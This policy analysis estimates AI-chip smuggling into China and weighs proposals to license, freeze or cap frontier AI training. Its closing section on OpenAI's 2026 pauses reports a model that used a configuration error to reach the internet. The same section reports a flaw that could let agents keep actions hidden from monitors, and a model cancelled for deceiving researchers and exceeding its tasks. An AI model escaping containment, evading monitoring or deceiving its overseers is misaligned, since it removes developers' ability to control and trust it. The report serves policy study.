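|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2024 | 136,000 (CNAS) | 169,000 |
| H100-equivalents in 2024 | 103,000 (CNAS) | 159,000 |
| Chips in 2025 | 216,000 (ChinaTalk) | 280,000 |
| H100-equivalents in 2025 | 312,000 (ChinaTalk) | 480,000 |

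The estimates differ more in computing capacity than in number of chips, because Epoch AI assumes a larger share of the chips were recent models. In 2025 it counts about 1.7 H100-equivalents per chip, compared with 1.4 in the earlier estimate.

The broad agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Epoch AI modelled its resale method on the CNAS work and took several ranges from it, while Zakaria projected the CNAS figure forward. If CNAS was wrong about how much a typical seller sells, the later estimates may contain the same error.

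CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Their advertised stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable, since a listing does not prove that the seller has the chips.

### The share of China's computing power

Epoch AI says the alleged cases total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the computing capacity that China imported legally or made itself. This implies a lawful supply of about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, which gives the following shares.

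| Estimate | Smuggled | Lawful | Smuggled share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 290,000 | 1.2 million | 19% |
| Middle | 660,000 | 1.2 million | 35% |
| High | 1.6 million | 1.2 million | 57% |

The lawful supply used to calculate these shares is also an estimate, but the shares don't reflect its uncertainty. They also exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so they cover the hardware inside China rather than all the computing power Chinese companies can use.

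CNAS estimated that in 2024 alone, smuggling provided about 10% (range 1% to 40%) of the capacity China acquired for training models and 6% (range 1% to 30%) of the capacity for running them. Smuggling appears to have grown in 2025, which would explain some of the gap between these figures and the 35%.

### The H20 episode

If tighter controls push buyers towards smugglers, the licence requirement on the H20 should have increased illegal trade between April and July 2025. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers had brought at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China in those three months. Singh (2025) repeats this report in *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs* but says Reuters could not verify it.

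The timing is consistent with the restriction pushing trade into illegal channels, but the report gives no comparable figure for the previous three months. Epoch AI converts the $1 billion into about 44,000 H100-equivalents. Using its own model, it estimates that about 52,000 were smuggled in the last quarter of 2024, before the restriction. These figures don't show a jump in smuggling, though they can't be compared directly because the first covers only what reporters found and the second includes an allowance for undetected trade.

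The smuggled chips were also different from the ones the government had just restricted. Distributors sold the B200, which was the most popular, and the H100 and H200, all of which were already controlled before April. The B200 was new, and Chinese distributors started selling it to data-centre suppliers in May, so illegal sales of it might have taken off that spring even if the H20 had remained freely available.

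A rough calculation shows how much the displacement share depends on whether the smuggling would have happened without the restriction. China had imported about 220,000 H100-equivalents of H20s in the at most 16 months since the chip's introduction in 2024, so lawful imports averaged at least 41,000 a quarter. If the restriction ended these imports and caused all of the 44,000 in reported smuggling, illegal chips replaced roughly all of the lost imports. If buyers would have smuggled half of those chips anyway, the displacement share was closer to 50%, and if they would have smuggled all of them, it was zero. The *Financial Times* figure is a minimum, so the restriction may have caused more smuggling than this calculation assumes.

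The reversal in July could have provided a second test, since smuggling should have fallen once lawful sales resumed. Epoch AI says grey-market demand seemed to fall at first. But the Chinese government then restricted H20 imports, and it is unclear whether smuggling recovered.

Epoch AI's annual totals also can't show whether the restriction increased illegal trade, because some of the estimated increase in 2025 comes from an assumption in its model. Epoch AI assumed that the largest sellers could handle more chips during the restriction, partly because the *Financial Times* had described a seller that handled $400 million worth.

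### Whether the controls fail or bind

CNAS concludes that smuggling probably undermines the controls significantly. Under the middle estimate, more than a third of the computing capacity in China arrived illegally, and some smuggling cases involved thousands of chips. Enforcement has been weak. CNAS calculates that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, more than double BIS's annual spending on enforcing all export controls.

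Smuggling on this scale also suggests that buyers can't get what they want legally. Leland Miller, of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, told Axios that such schemes would not exist without "an enormous desperation" for advanced chips in China. This shows that the controls burden buyers, but not that they leave China with much less computing power.

Prices better indicate how much the controls restrict supply. Epoch AI says that smuggled chips could sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In one case in its database, chips worth about $50 million sold for $103 million, and in another the price rose from $180 million to $230 million. Nobody has measured these buyers' price elasticity of demand, but if it were -0.5, prices 1.5 to 2 times as high would cut the quantity they buy by 18–29%, and if it were -1.5, by 46–65%.

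Some of the premium may be unrelated to the controls, because buyers elsewhere may also pay more when chips are scarce. CNAS also cites contrary evidence, a September 2024 *Financial Times* article headlined "Nvidia's AI Chips are Cheaper to Rent in China Than US". If rents were lower in China, smuggled chips can't have been very scarce there at the time, at least for companies that wanted to rent a few.

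Smuggled chips also come without the manufacturer's support. According to Singh, Nvidia told Reuters that it services and supports only authorised products, and that building data centres with smuggled ones is inefficient. Nvidia has a commercial interest in playing down smuggling, and a buyer with skilled engineers may manage without support. Even so, a smuggled chip is probably no more useful than a lawful one. As with CFCs, the controls therefore achieve something if they reduce total computing power in China, even if much of what remains is illegal.

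Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up roughly 3% of the world's AI computing capacity, about as much as the American company xAI had at the end of 2025. China's smuggled and lawful chips together make up around 8%. We would expect a low share if the controls limit China's supply, but its share might have been modest without them.

### Legal substitutes

Chinese companies can buy chips made in China, mainly by Huawei. CNAS says that American chips perform better, are available in larger numbers and have more mature software. Of 22 notable AI models developed only in China by early 2025 whose hardware was known, just two were trained on Chinese chips. This is evidence that Chinese chips were poor substitutes for training at that time. However, many companies mainly need chips to run models, and Chinese chips may have improved since.

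The H200 became another lawful option in 2026. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October, but then stopped shipping them, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. The Chinese government also limited the lawful supply. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing wants to depend less on American technology and had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 counts as about one H100 in computing capacity, so this stock had almost as much capacity as the middle estimate for all chips smuggled by the end of 2025.

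Renting computing power abroad was a much easier substitute. A Chinese company could use advanced chips in a Malaysian data centre without moving them to China, and this was generally lawful until November 2026. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had previously advised that the export rules did not cover providing computing capacity.

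Because Chinese companies can lawfully rent restricted chips abroad, evidence that they use these chips is harder to interpret. The Indian Express's *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models suggesting that developers trained them on Blackwell chips. The same patterns could appear whether the developers used smuggled chips in China or rented chips abroad.

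Nobody has published a reliable figure for the amount of rented computing, but it may be larger than smuggling. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion over the following year. At the prices in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, the smuggled chips in Epoch AI's middle estimate for 2025 would have cost about $8 billion. The comparison is crude, because the forecast is for a later year in a fast-growing market and may include lost sales to other customers.

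The November rule requires a licence for much of this previously legal remote access, so providing it without one becomes an unlicensed channel. The rule applies to data centres that give a Chinese company access to more than about 750 H100s' worth of computing power, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Existing suppliers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from using data centres in other countries to get around the chip controls.

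Rentals that continue without permission will now count as unlicensed use, and companies that lose access could turn to smuggled chips. A jump in resale prices inside China after November 2026, without a similar jump elsewhere, would suggest that companies were turning to smuggled chips.

### Why there is no displacement share

These estimates cover only smuggled chips. Calculating the share of lawful trade displaced into smuggling also requires estimating how many chips China would have obtained lawfully without the controls.

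The table shows what the middle estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would mean under three assumptions about that number. Lawful supply under the controls is 1.2 million in each row.

| Lawful supply without controls | Fall in lawful supply | Displacement share | Fall in total supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 0.8 million | 83% | 7% |
| 3 million | 1.8 million | 37% | 38% |
| 5 million | 3.8 million | 17% | 63% |

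The controls barely reduce China's supply in the first row and remove most of it in the last, although the amount of smuggling is the same in both. The smuggling estimate is also uncertain. In the middle row, the displacement share would be 16% at the low estimate and 89% at the high one.

China's purchases before October 2022 would be a poor baseline, because demand for AI chips soared worldwide after ChatGPT came out the following month. No other country is a close match either, because the United States has more of the largest AI companies and most other countries have far fewer companies that would buy chips on this scale. Without controls, Chinese buyers would also have competed for a limited supply of chips, which would have raised prices and left fewer for other countries.

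The 1.2 million also includes chips made in China, and the controls may have led Chinese companies to make more of them. If so, licensed imports fell by more than the table shows, and the displacement share is lower.

CNAS recommends software that lets owners prove where their chips are, partly because it would show how many chips smugglers have moved. This data could replace the guess about detection rates and make the estimates of smuggling much more precise, but it would not show how many chips China would have bought without the controls.

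## Frontier AI development: reasoning without a direct test

No government appears to have required a licence to train frontier models and then recorded who complied. Predictions about such a rule therefore have to draw on related laws, the computing power that training requires, and two occasions in 2026 when OpenAI held back its most advanced work.

### What the law requires now

New York comes closest to requiring permission. Its RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Under the section *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026), a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" such a model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or the information changes materially.

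A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

The federal Administrative Procedure Act counts registrations as licences, so in that broad sense New York will license frontier development. But a developer only has to file a statement and pay an assessment, and the state doesn't have to judge the model safe first. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. Fines for other failures, such as not reporting a serious incident, can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to The Paypers'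 *New York RAISE Act*, the state may also take other action against companies that don't register, but a spokesperson declined to explain how.

California has required published safety frameworks and incident reports since January 2026. Illinois will require much the same from January 2027, along with independent audits. In the European Union, developers must notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. China requires a security assessment and registration before companies offer many generative AI services to the public. This requirement is more like a licence than the others are, but it applies to the public service and not to training.

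The US federal government still relies on the voluntary framework in its June 2026 executive order, which does not authorise mandatory licensing. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), lets developers volunteer a model for government testing for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

Officials disagreed about this approach before the president signed the order. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), an official at the National Economic Council pushed for the wording against licensing, and David Sacks, who influences the president's AI policy, secured a voluntary framework when others wanted a mandatory one. The wording limits only how officials may read the order's section on frontier models. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and despite the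 wording, the government made Anthropic suspend foreign access to Fable 5 ten days after the signing.

### Proposals to license or halt development

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and colleagues (2023) made an early case for licensing, but only for the riskiest activities, where other regulation seemed inadequate. They warned that licensing could place an excessive burden on developers of the AI systems of the time. They also distinguished a licence to deploy a model widely from a licence to develop one. Companies in other high-risk industries usually need something like a deployment licence, but they argued that this might not be enough for AI because someone could steal or leak a dangerous model before its release.

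Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND both spoke in favour of AI licensing before the US Senate, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes an approval system of its own. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley also proposed licences conditional on risk management and testing before release.

Legisletter's *S. 2938* summarises a narrower bill that the two senators introduced in 2025. The Department of Energy would test systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The bill would treat publishing a model's weights as deployment, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. According to the text on Congress.wiki, nobody could deploy a covered system without complying, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day, a thousand times New York's daily penalty for a missing statement. This ban applies to deployment,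 so it would not by itself stop a company from training a system.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would intervene earlier. During its pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune any system above 10²⁵ operations, according to The Standard, and the new department would adjust that threshold every year. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose a "corporate death penalty" for companies that violate the rules and up to 20 years in prison for individuals, which they compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that companies would also have to give the department complete access to their data centres and computer systems.

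The FRONTIER Act, introduced by the Republican Jay Obernolte, would let developers proceed without prior permission. It would require independent audits and let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill has 11 co-sponsors from both parties.

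The November elections changed these bills' prospects. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the incoming Democratic majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House and at 56 to 44 in the Senate. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January. President Trump can veto bills the new Congress passes, and the Democrats are well short of the two-thirds needed to override him without Republican votes.

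Other proposals focus on hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments can control computing power more easily than data or algorithms. Large data centres are detectable, and chips can be counted by regulators or withheld by suppliers. Advanced chips are also a chokepoint, because nearly all users need them and a handful of companies dominate the supply chain. But Sastry and colleagues warn that badly designed controls could invade privacy and concentrate power, and that more efficient training would weaken the controls over time.

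The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty on this basis. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Governments would monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. The treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training, because such research would weaken the limit on operations. MIRI admits that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

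### The case against licensing

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, replied to Anderljung and colleagues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that an AI model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer, and that its developer cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse it. If developers had to prove a model safe before releasing it, he reasoned, they could never release it openly. He preferred to regulate how people use models in particular applications.

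Howard's other main concern was power. Licensed companies and governments would have full access to the strongest models while everyone else used restricted products. He expected that gap to attract people who wanted to seize or steal the models, so the controls might concentrate power and then fail.

Howard and Anderljung et al. agree that models can leak, but draw opposite conclusions. A development licence would allow time to prepare for a model's release if most developers could protect the model for years. If models usually leaked within weeks, the licence would achieve little and still favour licensed companies. Nobody has measured how often leaks occur, partly because someone who steals a model has no reason to disclose it.

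Mark Zuckerberg of Meta made a related argument in his 2024 letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He wrote that closing American models would not keep them from China, because skilled spies could steal them, and would put the United States and its allies at a disadvantage. But a year later he wrote that Meta would need to be careful about which models it released openly.

The Trump administration bases its objection on growth and competition. In its executive order, it attributes American leadership in AI partly to refusing to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". At the United Nations in September, Trump said of superintelligence, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

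Even a modest rule can be hard to enforce against foreign developers. Eden (2026), in *New York's RAISE Act*, notes that the act is worded broadly enough to cover a Chinese company whose model New Yorkers can use. But if that company has no American presence, the state's attorney general has no practical way to obtain its records or collect a fine. This is a good reason to doubt that one state can regulate the whole market, but a weaker reason to oppose regulating companies that train their models in the United States.

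### Freezing new developer licences

Under a licence freeze, companies that already had licences could continue training models, but nobody else could start. In Beijing, each number plate allowed one car, so limiting plates also limited new cars. A developer licence, by contrast, might cover any number of training runs of any size. Unless the freeze also capped their computing power, the licensed companies could keep advancing the frontier as fast as before.

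The people with a reason to evade a freeze are founders and investors who want to start a new laboratory, and smaller companies that want to grow. A frontier laboratory needs tens of thousands of chips and usually has to sell its model to recover the cost. Like a liquor shop trading illegally on Sundays, an unlicensed laboratory would therefore be hard to hide in the country that imposed the freeze.

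Newcomers could also continue lawfully by joining or buying a licensed company, though the freeze would raise the price of buying one. They could also build models below the compute threshold or adapt an open-weight model. Whether adapting a model was lawful would depend on how the rule counted computing operations. If it counted only the newcomer's own computing, a small company could work on a very capable model without a licence. If it added the computing used to make the original model, even a slight change might require a licence.

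A new company can move abroad more easily than an established one because it has fewer staff and data centres to move. Regulators would probably notice the move but couldn't inspect the training that followed. Beijing's lottery led many people to register cars in nearby cities, but no comparable estimate exists of how many AI laboratories would move, and they depend far more than car buyers on scarce staff and specialised suppliers.

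A freeze therefore seems unlikely to produce many secret laboratories, but it does little to reduce the risks of the most advanced models, since the companies most likely to build them keep their licences. Howard's objection about concentrated power also applies most directly here. The best argument for a freeze is that a regulator can supervise five developers more closely than fifty.

### Licences that expire

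An expiry rule would also bind the leading companies. Suppose a licence to develop and operate a frontier model lasted two years, and renewal required passing a new safety review. The authority would already know who each developer was, and customers could easily see if a company kept selling a model after its licence lapsed.

Internal use of a model is much harder to detect. A company could withdraw a model from sale and still use it to write software or design the next model. New York's quarterly summaries will give regulators some information about internal use, but the developers write them. To check these summaries, an authority would need the kind of access Sanders and Casar propose.

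Singapore avoids a similar problem by making owners prove that they have scrapped or exported a car. The closest equivalent for AI would be proof that the developer had deleted the model's weights. This would be weaker evidence, because a developer who deleted one copy of the weights could still have another.

Expiry has even less effect on a model whose weights are already public, because people who downloaded them can keep using them. A developer that expected to fail its next review might publish its weights before the deadline. The release would be obvious, but the authority could only punish the developer, not recall the copies. Review of open-weight models therefore matters most before release.

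The length of a licence also matters because the technology changes quickly. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it falls ninefold during a two-year licence. New York's requirement to update a statement after a material change deals with part of this problem, but a change made by another developer, such as a more efficient training method, would not trigger it.

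Slow reviews could undo the rule. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal licence for a continuing activity stays valid until the agency decides on its renewal, provided the holder applied on time. If the agency is overloaded, a two-year licence could therefore lawfully last much longer.

Authorities may also find it hard to refuse a renewal once many people depend on a model. Owners of old vehicles in Delhi resisted limits on them because they had expected to keep driving. An AI company could at least plan for a review announced when it received its licence. Its customers might still oppose losing a product they used every day, and that opposition would make developers more confident of renewal.

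### Banning training above a compute threshold

A compute threshold applies only to the few organisations able to carry out very large training runs. A run near the frontier occupies a large data centre for weeks or months, which needs chips, cooling and hundreds of megawatts of power. An authority that knows where the chips are has a good chance of finding an illegal run, but chip smuggling means governments don't always know.

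A large company could move its training abroad, but it would need to build or rent data centres there and obtain chips that the United States could refuse to export. A ban limited to American companies might also help foreign ones, because the chips that American companies stopped buying would become cheaper and easier to obtain. For this reason, Sanders and Casar's bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls.

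The simplest lawful response is to stay below the threshold. If every developer did so, the displacement share would be zero. The ban could still fail if developers learned to get dangerous capabilities from smaller training runs. The American freeze on machine guns met a similar problem decades later, when cheap conversion devices appeared, but training methods improve much faster than gun technology.

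*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared models released between 2012 and 2023 and estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell about 2.8-fold a year. The 95% interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, or an annual fall of between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold.

The table applies this to a capability that now takes 10²⁶ operations. A threefold annual fall is close to Ho and colleagues' central estimate, and a sixfold fall is just beyond the fast end of their interval. The table also includes a much faster sixteenfold fall because their data end in 2023 and measure how well a model predicts text, not how well it performs useful tasks. The last two columns assume that an H100 performs 4×10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of its maximum, and costs $2 an hour to rent.

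| Annual fall in computation needed | Operations needed after two years | Time on 1,000 H100s | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 7.9 years | $139 million |
| 3-fold | 1.1×10²⁵ | 11 months | $15 million |
| 6-fold | 2.8×10²⁴ | 80 days | $3.9 million |
| 16-fold | 3.9×10²³ | 11 days | $0.5 million |

The costs leave out staff, data and failed attempts, so a real project would cost considerably more. Even so, the difference between the rows is large enough to change who could do it. A group with 1,000 chips wouldn't try a project that took 7.9 years, but many companies and universities could try one that took 80 days.

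If the computation needed for the capability fell threefold each year, it would drop below the 10²⁵ threshold in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act after about two years and one month. If it fell sixfold each year, this would take about 15 months, and if it fell sixteenfold, about 10 months. Dropping below MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ would take about twice as long in each case, because the computation needed would have to fall a hundredfold instead of tenfold.

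Small developers may benefit less from better training methods than these figures suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested many of the past decade's improvements in small experiments. It found that much of the efficiency gain appears only in large training runs, and that progress for small models has been far slower than people had assumed. If that pattern continues, a threshold would remain useful for longer than the table implies.

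Some methods could weaken a threshold sooner. A developer can train a small model on a stronger model's answers, which may take much less computation than developing the same abilities independently. A finished model can also perform better if it uses more computation on each answer, which a threshold based on training does not count.

An authority could lower the threshold each year, as the act would allow. To keep up with a threefold annual fall, it would have to reduce 10²⁵ to about 1.1×10²⁴ after two years. The rule would then cover many more organisations, most of them working on harmless models, and the authority would have to inspect them all. It would also have to guess how far to lower the threshold, because the interval from Ho and colleagues allows for anything from a threefold to a 28-fold fall over two years.

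Some lawmakers would instead regulate what a model can do. According to Crowell & Moring, Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable ones, until federal safeguards are in place. Such a rule would not become outdated as training costs fall. But an authority can test a model's abilities only once the model exists, whereas it can check a planned training run against a compute threshold before the run starts. A rule could use both by requiring tests for models whose training compute exceeds the threshold.

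### Why control of older capabilities weakens first

More efficient training lets small developers catch up with old models, but large developers can use the same improvements to build better ones. Epoch AI estimates that xAI had computing capacity equivalent to about 660,000 H100s at the end of 2025. Under the table's assumptions, that many chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in less than five days, or about 2.3×10²⁷ in 100 days. A group with 1,000 H100s could perform about 3.5×10²⁴ in 100 days. This comparison overstates the gap, since a large company wouldn't normally devote all its chips to one model, but even a tenth of xAI's capacity would be about 66 times the smaller group's.

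If training becomes three times as efficient for everyone, the large company keeps its 660-fold advantage. The small group can now match an older model, but the frontier has also advanced. A compute threshold can therefore still hinder secret development at the frontier after it no longer prevents older capabilities from spreading.

This matters because harm depends on what a capability allows people to do, not on whether it is new. A model that can help someone cause a catastrophe doesn't become safer when a better one appears, though defenders may have improved by then. A two-year delay could be valuable if software companies used it to repair the flaws that a model could exploit, and almost worthless otherwise.

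Open-weight models shorten the delay because other people can use them without training their own. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by roughly a year. In 2025, it put the average gap at about three months. By June 2026, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had nearly matched Claude Opus 4.8, though Anthropic had already released the more capable Fable 5.

The lag is an average across many abilities, and an open-weight model that does well on public tests may be weaker at the task a regulator worries about. Future lags could be longer. If a ban stopped American companies from advancing, developers elsewhere would have fewer published ideas and model outputs to learn from, but the American models they were trying to match would no longer be improving.

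Restricting only training would leave existing open-weight models available to everyone. A rule that also covered the release of model weights could delay new open-weight models, and it would be fairly easy to enforce against known domestic companies because publishing a model is a public act. It would not bind a foreign developer unless that developer's government adopted a similar rule. A single foreign developer that releases its weights can supply users worldwide, because they can copy the model freely, whereas one that keeps its model private adds only one more organisation with the capability.

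For the same reason, the displacement share can be a poor guide to the danger. Suppose a ban stops 19 of 20 projects and the last continues in secret. The displacement share is 5%, which would be an excellent result for a ban on cigarettes. But if any single project could cause a catastrophe, the ban has reduced the risk only to the extent that the remaining project is slower or less likely to succeed than the other 19 would have been. It may well be, because it has to hide and has fewer staff, but it may also take less care over safety.

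### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company strengthened its defences during the pause. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October without internet access.

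The pause was voluntary and lasted less than a month. OpenAI kept its staff and chips and expected to resume, so it had no reason to move abroad or train in secret. The pause is therefore weak evidence of how a company would respond to a ban that lasted for years, but it does show that a leading developer can stop training and restart it.

The pause also shows how little outsiders can see. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October. An inspector with access to the data centre would have known sooner, but customers and the public had to rely on the company.

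Even with access to a company, outside reviewers may not learn everything. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that could have let AI agents inside OpenAI keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. An authority trying to supervise internal use would face the same difficulty, possibly with a less cooperative company.

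At the end of September, OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that in internal tests the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. Cancelling a release protects the public less from a model that acts on its own than from one that people might misuse, because the developer can still run the model internally.

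As with the restricted first release of GPT-5.6, customers had little reason to look for unlicensed access to a model they had never used. They could still use GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched earlier in September, or GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which it released the week before the cancellation. Some may have chosen a rival's model instead, but no published figures appear to separate them from people who would have switched anyway.

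It is also unclear whether rival developers took advantage. A model released that autumn would have been in development for months, so its release after the pause would not show that the pause caused it. Better evidence would be a rival bringing forward a training run, buying computing power that OpenAI had given up, or hiring OpenAI's researchers. But OpenAI kept its chips and staff, and a gap of a few weeks left rivals little time to respond. A halt of a year or more would give them much more time to respond and a stronger reason to do so.
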